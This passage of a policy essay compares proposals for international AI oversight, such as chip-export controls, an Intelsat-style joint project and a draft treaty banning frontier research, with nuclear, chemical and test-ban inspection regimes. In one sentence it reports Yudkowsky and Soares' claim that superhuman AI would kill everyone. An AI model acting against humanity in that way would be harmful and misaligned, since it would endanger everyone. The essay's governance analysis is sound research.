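A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to join. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. The NPT has a similar rule for nuclear exports. The agreement could work with few members, because the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield estimates that it would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country couldn't stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long.

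Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of the United States and its allies. He doubts China would join, given its rivalry with the United States, its anger over US limits on chip exports, and allied fears of Chinese espionage. Such an agency might control who else gets advanced chips, but it would have no inspectors in one of the two leading AI countries. Countries outside the alliance might see it as a way to keep them behind, a complaint Bhabha made about the IAEA in 1956.

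The plan also depends on the United States continuing its policies. Belfield based it on domestic rules that the United States was starting to apply, but President Trump revoked the main order four months later. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips to China. If the United States uses chips to bargain over trade, it can't easily reserve them as a reward for passing inspections.

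### A project that several countries own

Some proposals would have governments build advanced AI together. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) use Intelsat, the organisation that created the first global network of communications satellites, as their model. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically important mental work.

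The United States founded Intelsat in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested money and received satellite service, a return on their investment and access to the technology. An American company, Comsat, managed the system. By 1969 it reached every inhabited continent.

Votes depended on how much each member was expected to use the system. The United States started with 60.1 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 per cent between them, which left the Europeans with about 31 per cent. The most important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so the United States had to win over at least one European government. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days, some decisions, including those on budgets and launches, needed only the American votes plus another 8.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia could supply that, so the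 Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them for good.

The founders had agreed to renegotiate these terms later. The new agreement took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent and began moving management from Comsat to Intelsat. This is a useful precedent for AI because a leading country accepted less control over time in return for a quick start on favourable terms.

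An AI version of Intelsat would probably also begin under American control, with allies holding enough votes to influence major decisions. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the United States needs its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, which should strengthen the allies' position. They present Intelsat as one model to consider and don't claim that a joint project is the best approach.

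The joint project's main weakness is that it would control only its own systems. The Soviet Union launched a rival satellite network in 1971, and Intelsat could do nothing about it, but that network stayed small and did little harm. A rival AI project might be dangerous even if it were small, so the joint project would still need some way to inspect everyone else. It would also have to win over or take over private companies that already have the technology, whereas in 1962 Congress could create Comsat for the purpose.

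### A body that could forbid development

The most restrictive plan is a draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The treaty would restrict research as well as training, because better methods could let someone train an equally capable AI with fewer chips.

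Article IX of the draft sets out how to check compliance with the research ban. Each country would have an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish forbidden work and collect reports of accidental discoveries. International staff could interview researchers, monitor where people who once did the banned research live and work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. An Executive Council would receive their findings.

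A note to the draft suggests that there may be few people to watch. It cites David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. But that is an estimate of how many people could lead such a project, and many more know enough to help.

Research is also much harder to define than a quantity of chips. A mathematician who finds a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers might help weather forecasters and AI developers equally. Inspectors would have to study people's ideas and careers, and in 1946 Lilienthal's group expected Americans to find such scrutiny obnoxious. Accepting it to prevent extinction is reasonable if the danger is as great as described in the draft, but governments would have to believe that before signing.

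### From OpenAI's suggestion to American refusal

In May 2023 OpenAI proposed an international body, similar to the IAEA, that could vet compliance with safety standards, restrict deployment and track the use of computing power. According to TRT World, Guterres told reporters the following month that he favoured the idea but that "only member states can create it". Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, also supported it and wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation.

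Guterres set up an advisory body, which he could do without a treaty. Its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, helped lead to the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, neither of which has the power to inspect. Belfield notes that a French government commission went further and recommended a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and how to audit them. But at the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a non-binding declaration.

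In February 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a summit in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He argued that bureaucracy and central control would get in the way of the technology's benefits. The same month, the General Assembly approved the scientific panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

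Kratsios's objection about bureaucracy has some merit, as the slow growth of nuclear inspection shows. But it applies much less to a panel that only writes reports, which the United States also voted against.

AI companies also disagree among themselves. Leading figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Nvidia's view matters especially because an inspectorate that counted chips would rely on the company's records. In September Trump brought executives together to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation.

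### The Norwegian-Finnish call

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal at the UN. It asks companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and it asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also urges UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help with verification and bring governments together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

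Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported the appeal at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The leaders of the United States and China were not among them, nor were those of Britain, despite Sunak's earlier enthusiasm, or France, despite its commission's plan for a world organisation.

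Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews. Stubb told Politico that he would prefer something similar within the UN but wanted to keep other options open, so that nobody rejected the idea just because the UN was involved. Støre hoped that the G7, and the G20 under Britain's coming presidency, would take it up, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Moving the talks to a smaller group might make it easier for Washington to take part, though China isn't in the G7.

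The appeal commits its signatories to little, because governments that promise to "explore" an institution can support it without offering money or accepting inspectors, as many did with France's satellite agency. Bringing governments together when AI crosses a threshold would be useful in a crisis, but someone would first have to measure the capability, and the governments would still have to agree on what to do. The signatories have some influence over hardware, since ASML is a Dutch company.

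### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Stubb argued that safety limits would benefit both the United States and China. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington three days after the appeal launched. Afterwards the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology, according to Reuters. The Chinese statement also described an AI dialogue.

These talks involve the two governments that matter most, which no UN proposal has done so far. The governments could begin by sharing information about accidents, without first agreeing on what inspectors may see. But neither has agreed to let the other check anything, and countries outside the talks have no say. The early arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union also did without inspectors, but satellites were far more useful for verifying those agreements than they would be for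 an AI agreement.

Russia has shown less interest in an agency. Kozyulin doubts that governments could control the spread of AI. This is one analyst's opinion, though he works at a foreign ministry academy. Russia could also veto Security Council action against a country that broke the rules, as it did to protect Syria.

### What poorer countries want

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua reported that participants called for more investment in AI skills in developing countries and for shared regional pools of the chips that run AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

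The UN already offers some help. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that the UN's training network has 27 centres in five regions, and that Guterres has proposed a global fund. Nuclear inspection came with a similar offer of technical help, but the IAEA's aid is small. Access to chips would be a much stronger reason to accept inspections, because many countries want chips and few can make them. It would also make inspection harder, since each new regional pool of chips would be another site to check.

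The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate and verify its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He compared AI to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said had earned trust because governments held their makers to account.

### The choice of the next Secretary-General

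Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor will inherit these plans. Hickok and colleagues consider the choice of successor critical for AI. The Security Council needs at least nine votes and no veto from a permanent member to recommend a candidate. It held its tenth informal vote at the end of November. The results below come from Infokava's *Радбез ООН вдесяте не обрав наступника Гутерреша* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

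| Candidate | For | Against | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Every candidate faced a potential veto, and the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said the Council might have to consider an acting Secretary-General. The two candidates with the clearest views on an AI agency were doing badly. Ivonne A-Baki, who was far behind, wants governments to regulate AI like nuclear weapons and warned that a third world war would involve AI. Grossi, who runs the IAEA, doubts that an IAEA for AI would work.

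The next Secretary-General could keep AI on the agenda and support the scientific panel, but could not create an inspectorate. Guterres has favoured an agency since 2023, and governments still have not started negotiating one. The choice of Secretary-General therefore probably matters less than whether the US or Chinese government changes its mind.

### Objections to an IAEA for AI

Grossi, who knows what nuclear inspectors can do, said at a debate in July that "the diffuse way in which models are developed" made an AI equivalent difficult, according to Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race*. He would prefer a shared platform where countries and developers agree on rules for how AI behaves, with people kept involved in decisions. AbdulRasheed Hussain, a Nigerian policy analyst, replied that the most powerful companies might ignore voluntary rules unless someone could hold them to account.

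Belfield had already answered a similar objection, that AI is only software. He argues that training a frontier model takes huge data centres and that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies. The AI supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Between six and 59 manufacturers make each of the specialised nuclear goods under international export controls, while many steps in making an AI chip can each be done by only one to three companies.

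This is a good reply for the training of the largest models. Grossi's objection is stronger once others have copied a model or trained it further. Belfield accepts that the case for his plan would weaken if algorithms improved or training were spread across many sites.

Other critics say that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but don't agree about AI. Belfield replies that leading governments already see frontier AI as a possible threat to national security, and that testing models will produce better evidence. Concern has grown, as he expected. But the United States can worry about AI and still oppose an international agency, so more evidence of danger may not be enough. The critics also overstate how much governments agreed in 1957, since they founded the IAEA before they had agreed to comprehensive inspections.

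A harsher criticism is that the IAEA is a poor model because it has "already failed", as Watson put it in 2023 (quoted by Belfield). Belfield replies that most assessments credit the agency with building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. That has been harder to argue since the agency lost access in Iran. It did detect Iran's violations, but it had no way to make Iran let its inspectors back in.

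An AI agency backed by chip suppliers might do somewhat better against a country like Iran. Iran had its own centrifuges and could keep enriching uranium without foreign help. A country that can't make advanced chips would fall behind within a few years of losing access to new ones. Threatening to cut off chips would do little against the United States, which designs most of the leading ones, or China, which is building its own industry.

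International inspectors might also take a company's secrets back to their own countries, which is partly why Trager and colleagues prefer national regulators. Belfield would admit international inspectors only to the largest sites, and only to check randomly chosen chips for tampering. That would protect more secrets than a full audit, but the inspectors would learn little about the model itself and would have to rely on the safety institutes to judge whether it was dangerous.

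## What the cases show when they are compared

Supporters and critics of an AI agency argue mostly about the IAEA, but five other cases also offer lessons. The table compares all six on the same five questions. It also shows how long each took to start inspecting and whether the leading powers, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), took part.

| | Atomic authority (1946 plan) | IAEA | ISMA | CTBTO | OPCW | Biological convention |
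|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Uranium and thorium, from the mine onwards | Kilograms of nuclear material | Objects visible from space | Tremors, sounds and radioactive traces | Listed chemicals and the plants that make them | Nothing |
| Who may look | Its own staff | International inspectors, mostly at declared sites | International analysts, usually with the suspect's consent | Shared sensors, with inspectors only once the treaty is in force | International inspectors, anywhere after a challenge | Nobody by right |
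| Who decides | The UN, with no veto | A board of 35 governments | Another UN body | Each government | A council of 41 governments and the full membership | The Security Council |
| What members gain | Licensed nuclear technology | Nuclear trade and technical help | Satellite evidence | Sensor data | Trade in chemicals | Little beyond the ban |
| What follows a violation | Penalties agreed in advance | A report to the Security Council | A report of the facts | An inspection, once the treaty is in force | Loss of votes, or referral to the Security Council | A complaint to the Security Council |
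| Years from proposal to working inspections | Never | About 8 for small reactors, over 17 for all material | Never | 21 to start the network, with no inspections yet | About 25 | None after 54 |
| Leading powers | The US proposed it and the Soviet Union refused | Both joined, but inspection of their own plants is voluntary | Neither supported it | Both host stations, but neither is now a ratifier | Both joined | Both joined, but the US rejected inspections in 2001 |

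The number of years depends on the starting point. The table counts from Eisenhower's 1953 speech for the IAEA, from the 1976 expert group for the test ban, and, for chemical weapons, from 1972, when the biological ban went ahead separately. Counting from the 1958 talks on test monitoring would raise the CTBTO's figure from 21 years to 39. But on any reasonable count, every body took at least 17 years before inspections covered its whole field.

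The 1946 plan had the toughest penalties in the table, and governments rejected it. Perhaps governments accept inspectors only when enforcement is weak. But the plan also called for ownership of the world's uranium, so we can't tell from this case which of the two demands governments found unacceptable.

### What 128 agreements add

A larger sample of cases might help. Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre has built a database of arms-control agreements since 1817, which it describes in *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. In April 2026, about 60 people spent two days searching the database for lessons for AI.

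Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements by their level of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body can check compliance. At lower levels, governments report on themselves or can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements have no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. That decline is striking, but the 40 per cent figure is less so, because the database includes agreements from long before satellites or an international inspectorate existed.

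*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examines the 99 verification arrangements in the database. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 arrangements. For 13 years, for example, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. In treaties among many countries, international bodies do the inspecting in 18 of 38 arrangements. This makes sense, since it would be impractical for 190 governments to all inspect one another.

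Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* finds that international inspectors use remote monitoring far more often than countries inspecting each other, but this finding rests on little data. Only 21 of the 99 arrangements involve an international body, and several can belong to the same treaty. The gap may also come partly from how researchers classify monitoring. The United States and the Soviet Union watched each other constantly with their own satellites, and Leklem and Maheshwari count the rules protecting those satellites separately. All ten promises in the data not to interfere with them are in two-country treaties. The superpowers may therefore have used as much remote monitoring as anyone, without assigning it to inspectors.

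Chennery and colleagues also found that international bodies conduct the inspections under nine of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections. They take this as a sign that a neutral inspector's credibility matters most when one country accuses another. But the data only cover what treaties allow, and no government seems to have requested a challenge inspection through the OPCW, the best-known of these arrangements.

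Other researchers coded the same 128 agreements for the power to inspect, the burden of reporting and compliance, and the right to contest a finding. Agreements with stronger inspection powers also impose heavier burdens, but they don't provide correspondingly stronger rights to contest findings. Treaties among many countries offer more consultation and weaker inspection than treaties between two. An AI agency could repeat this pattern by giving most countries a seat and a complaints procedure while the few with frontier companies decide what counts as compliance.

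Even this coding can miss the worst inequalities. The NPT looks only mildly unequal if one counts its provisions, but it requires inspections just in countries without nuclear weapons. Researchers have to check whom each provision applies to in order to see this.

*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. The score combines six features, such as how much inspectors can see and whether a government can delay them. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow scored highest, led by the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons with 58.7. The 2015 Iran deal came next with 48.8. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions, which Miars and colleagues attribute to politics.

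The researchers chose the weights, though they let readers change them. Small differences on this scale probably mean very little. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, scored 18.8, slightly more than the Antarctic Treaty, which gives some members a right to inspect.

Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, found no statistically significant evidence that governments are more likely to sign but not ratify treaties with strict inspection, as one might expect if inspection scared them away. If anything, treaties with more verification had a slightly smaller gap between signatures and ratifications. They suspect that domestic politics matters more, but acknowledge that their result can't show it. They also point out that companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with laxer rules.

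This is mildly encouraging for an AI treaty, but negotiators usually remove whatever important governments would refuse before a treaty opens for signature. A strict treaty that survives negotiation has therefore already passed the hardest stage. The biological inspection protocol of 2001 never opened for signature, so it doesn't count as a treaty that governments failed to ratify.

The Uppsala studies and the work on who can contest findings all use the same database, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. More than 20 teams took part in the two-day event, and the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* page presents only some of their results. With that many people searching the same data, someone will find a pattern by chance. The numbers are useful for describing what governments have agreed to, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular design would make an AI treaty succeed,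 because the politics that produced each design also affected how well the treaty worked.

### When proof of compliance also helps a rival

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer an explanation for these patterns. Two rivals could often save money and reduce danger by limiting their weapons. To trust a deal, each needs enough access to detect cheating by the other. But that access may also expose weaknesses that the other could exploit in a war. A deal is possible only if

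least access that would reveal cheating ≤ most access the inspected country can safely allow

If the first amount is larger, the rivals will keep arming even though both would prefer a deal that worked, and this can happen without either acting in bad faith.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) identifies three ways that technology can change this balance. Better satellites help because they can watch without permission, so an agreement that relies on them exposes nothing new. Better concealment hurts because inspectors need more access. On-site instruments help if the inspected country can confirm that they collect only what the agreement allows, as with the OPCW's blinded chemical analyser.

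Some exposure is unavoidable. If an agreement requires a government to reveal where its bases are, no instrument can make that information useless to an attacker. The uranium survey in the Baruch Plan had this problem.

The theory fits the test-ban network well. Sensors in one country can detect an explosion in another and reveal little else, so they need little access. The theory also explains how American officials could complain that the biological protocol was both too weak and too intrusive. Visits detailed enough to find a weapons programme might have exposed more than the companies could accept. But the theory is easy to apply after the fact, because nobody can measure either side of the inequality. A government that simply wants more weapons can also claim that inspection would endanger it.

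*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to AI. Daley imagines that the United States and China agree to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop training, but each would get warning of what the other was doing. Inspectors would need records of how the chips were used. Those records might also show how often a company runs experiments, where its bottlenecks are and how fast the country could mobilise its computers for military work.

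Better analysis could make this worse. An AI system that spots a forbidden run in a set of power readings might also work out a company's development schedule from them, and a rival could store the readings until it had a better system. Daley expects a vicious circle:

1. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access.
2. Restricted access leaves more doubt about whether it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks.
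4. Stricter checks increase the fear of spying.

In the test-ban talks of early 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt was acceptable, and neither came from a seismologist. Later that year, governments left underground tests out of the ban.

The joint work of Soviet and Western scientists on test monitoring suggests the circle can be broken. Daley wants similar joint testing for AI, in much shorter cycles, and monitoring that lets the inspected side check exactly what leaves its data centres. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods would work against a hostile government.

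Daley's plan also depends on the leading country being willing to warn its rival. It has little reason to do so if it expects a small lead to become permanent, and monitoring technology can't change that.

### An earlier comparison of five agreements

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the purpose, powers, decision-making and violations of five international arrangements. They are the IAEA, the OPCW, the Biological Weapons Convention, the START treaties and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of countries that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods.

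The two additions, New START and the Wassenaar group, are useful because each failed in a different way. Under New START, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces. Russia halted the inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, blaming Western support for Ukraine. The inspection rules were good, but an unrelated war made them useless. The treaty expired in February 2026. The Wassenaar group makes every decision by consensus and cannot expel a member, so Russia has been able to block updates to the lists of controlled goods. Other governments have had to coordinate new controls outside the group.

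Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement needs strong verification, some extra influence for the leading countries, a way to keep up with technology and benefits for members. These conclusions are sensible, but governments adopted all five of the arrangements in the study. A study without the Baruch Plan or ISMA can't show which of these features would stop governments from agreeing. Strong verification, for example, looks essential in a comparison of the OPCW with the biological convention, but it was what Stalin most wanted to avoid.

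Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection by outside experts, studied a different set of institutions, including those for aviation, climate science and banking. Microsoft concluded that it is more important to ask which functions AI governance needs than which institution it should copy. The question about functions is better, but Microsoft sells AI and has an interest in which functions governments choose.

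### Four common lessons, tested

People who draw on this history often say that nothing works unless the leading powers consent, and the Baruch Plan and ISMA support that claim. The best counter-example is the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, bombs that scatter many smaller ones. Governments set up their own negotiations because they were frustrated by UN talks in which any country could block a decision. They agreed on the goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and included campaign groups. Tefera and colleagues count 111 signatories.

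The United States, Russia and China did not sign, and Russia and Ukraine have since used the weapons. Countries can therefore make a treaty without the leading powers, and the treaty may embarrass those that ignore it, but its members can't inspect a country that stays out. This would be a serious gap in an AI treaty, since most frontier AI companies are American or Chinese.

Technical preparation may need less consent. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Programme* (2026) reports that in October 2025, 167 countries voted in a UN committee to create a group of 21 experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, and only Russia and the United States voted against. The group is due to start work in January 2027. The seismologists who prepared the test-ban network came from both superpowers and other countries, whereas the new group's work will show how far experts can get when the countries with the largest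 arsenals object.

Inspection seems to need clear rules about who may look at what, but it doesn't always need a ban to enforce. The Open Skies Treaty on aerial photography set no limit on any weapon, yet Miars and colleagues give it 36.5 points, more than the average for treaties on the most dangerous weapons. Daley's warning system for AI would work on the same basis. Open Skies was fragile, however, and the United States and Russia left within two years of each other. Other cases fit the common view that inspection must belong to a specific agreement. ISMA would have served many treaties and never came into being, while the OPCW and the CTBTO each serve one.

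The third lesson, that benefits bring members in, holds best for chemical weapons, because companies in countries outside the convention faced losing export sales. The biological weapons convention has 187 members despite offering them very little, because joining required so little of them. India refused to join the NPT, which it considered discriminatory, even though it wanted civilian nuclear technology.

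Countries that sign the test-ban treaty get its sensor data whether or not they ratify it, so the data give them no reason to ratify. An AI agency that offered chips or safety research would have more influence if members received them only after admitting inspectors.

Crises can create openings for stronger international oversight. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme led to the Additional Protocol, and Syria joined the chemical convention within weeks of the Ghouta attack. But Hiroshima did not produce international control of the bomb. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 helped bring about the test ban of the following year, but governments got that treaty quickly by dropping inspections. Frightened governments may accept whatever agreement they can sign soonest, and such agreements rarely create an inspectorate.

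A change of government may matter as much as a crisis. Vaynman argues that uncertainty from new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of her *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). Soviet policy on inspection changed under Gorbachev, and Syria's hidden weapons came to light after Assad fell. But people planning an AI agency can't choose when governments change, and a new leader can also end an agreement, as President Trump did with the Iran deal.

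### Few cases and a fast technology

Each of these four lessons concerns a condition that a case either has or lacks. Four such conditions can combine in 16 ways, but there are only six cases, so most combinations have never occurred and several explanations fit the record equally well. The cases are also not independent. Negotiators modelled the OPCW partly on the IAEA, and the same few governments decided the outcome of all six.

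Including failures helps reduce selection bias, but the Baruch Plan and ISMA are famous and well documented, and governments must have dropped many other ideas before anyone wrote them down. Kreps's dataset in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* covers agreements proposed since 1945 as well as those that took effect, so it is a better starting point for asking why some fail. It still can't include ideas that officials never proposed because they expected a refusal.

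The pace of AI development is a bigger problem for the comparison. The IAEA's inspection rules for small reactors came about eight years after the speech that proposed the agency. If the computing used to train frontier models kept doubling every six months, it would grow about 65,000-fold in that time. Money and electricity would almost certainly run short first, but even a small part of that growth would make the original rules obsolete. The OPCW has had less trouble with this because the chemical weapons that worried governments in 1997 are much the same today.

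Most of the delay in the older cases was political, however, and inspectors can start quickly once governments agree. Inspections began less than seven months after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1987 treaty that placed American inspectors at Votkinsk. For AI, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that governments could have a way to verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. This would require special monitoring hardware in the data centres and a separate computing site that both sides trusted.

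An AI agency would also struggle to hire people who could keep its rules up to date. Leklem and Maheshwari estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW makes most of its staff leave after seven years. An AI agency with the same rule would keep losing experienced staff to the companies it inspected.
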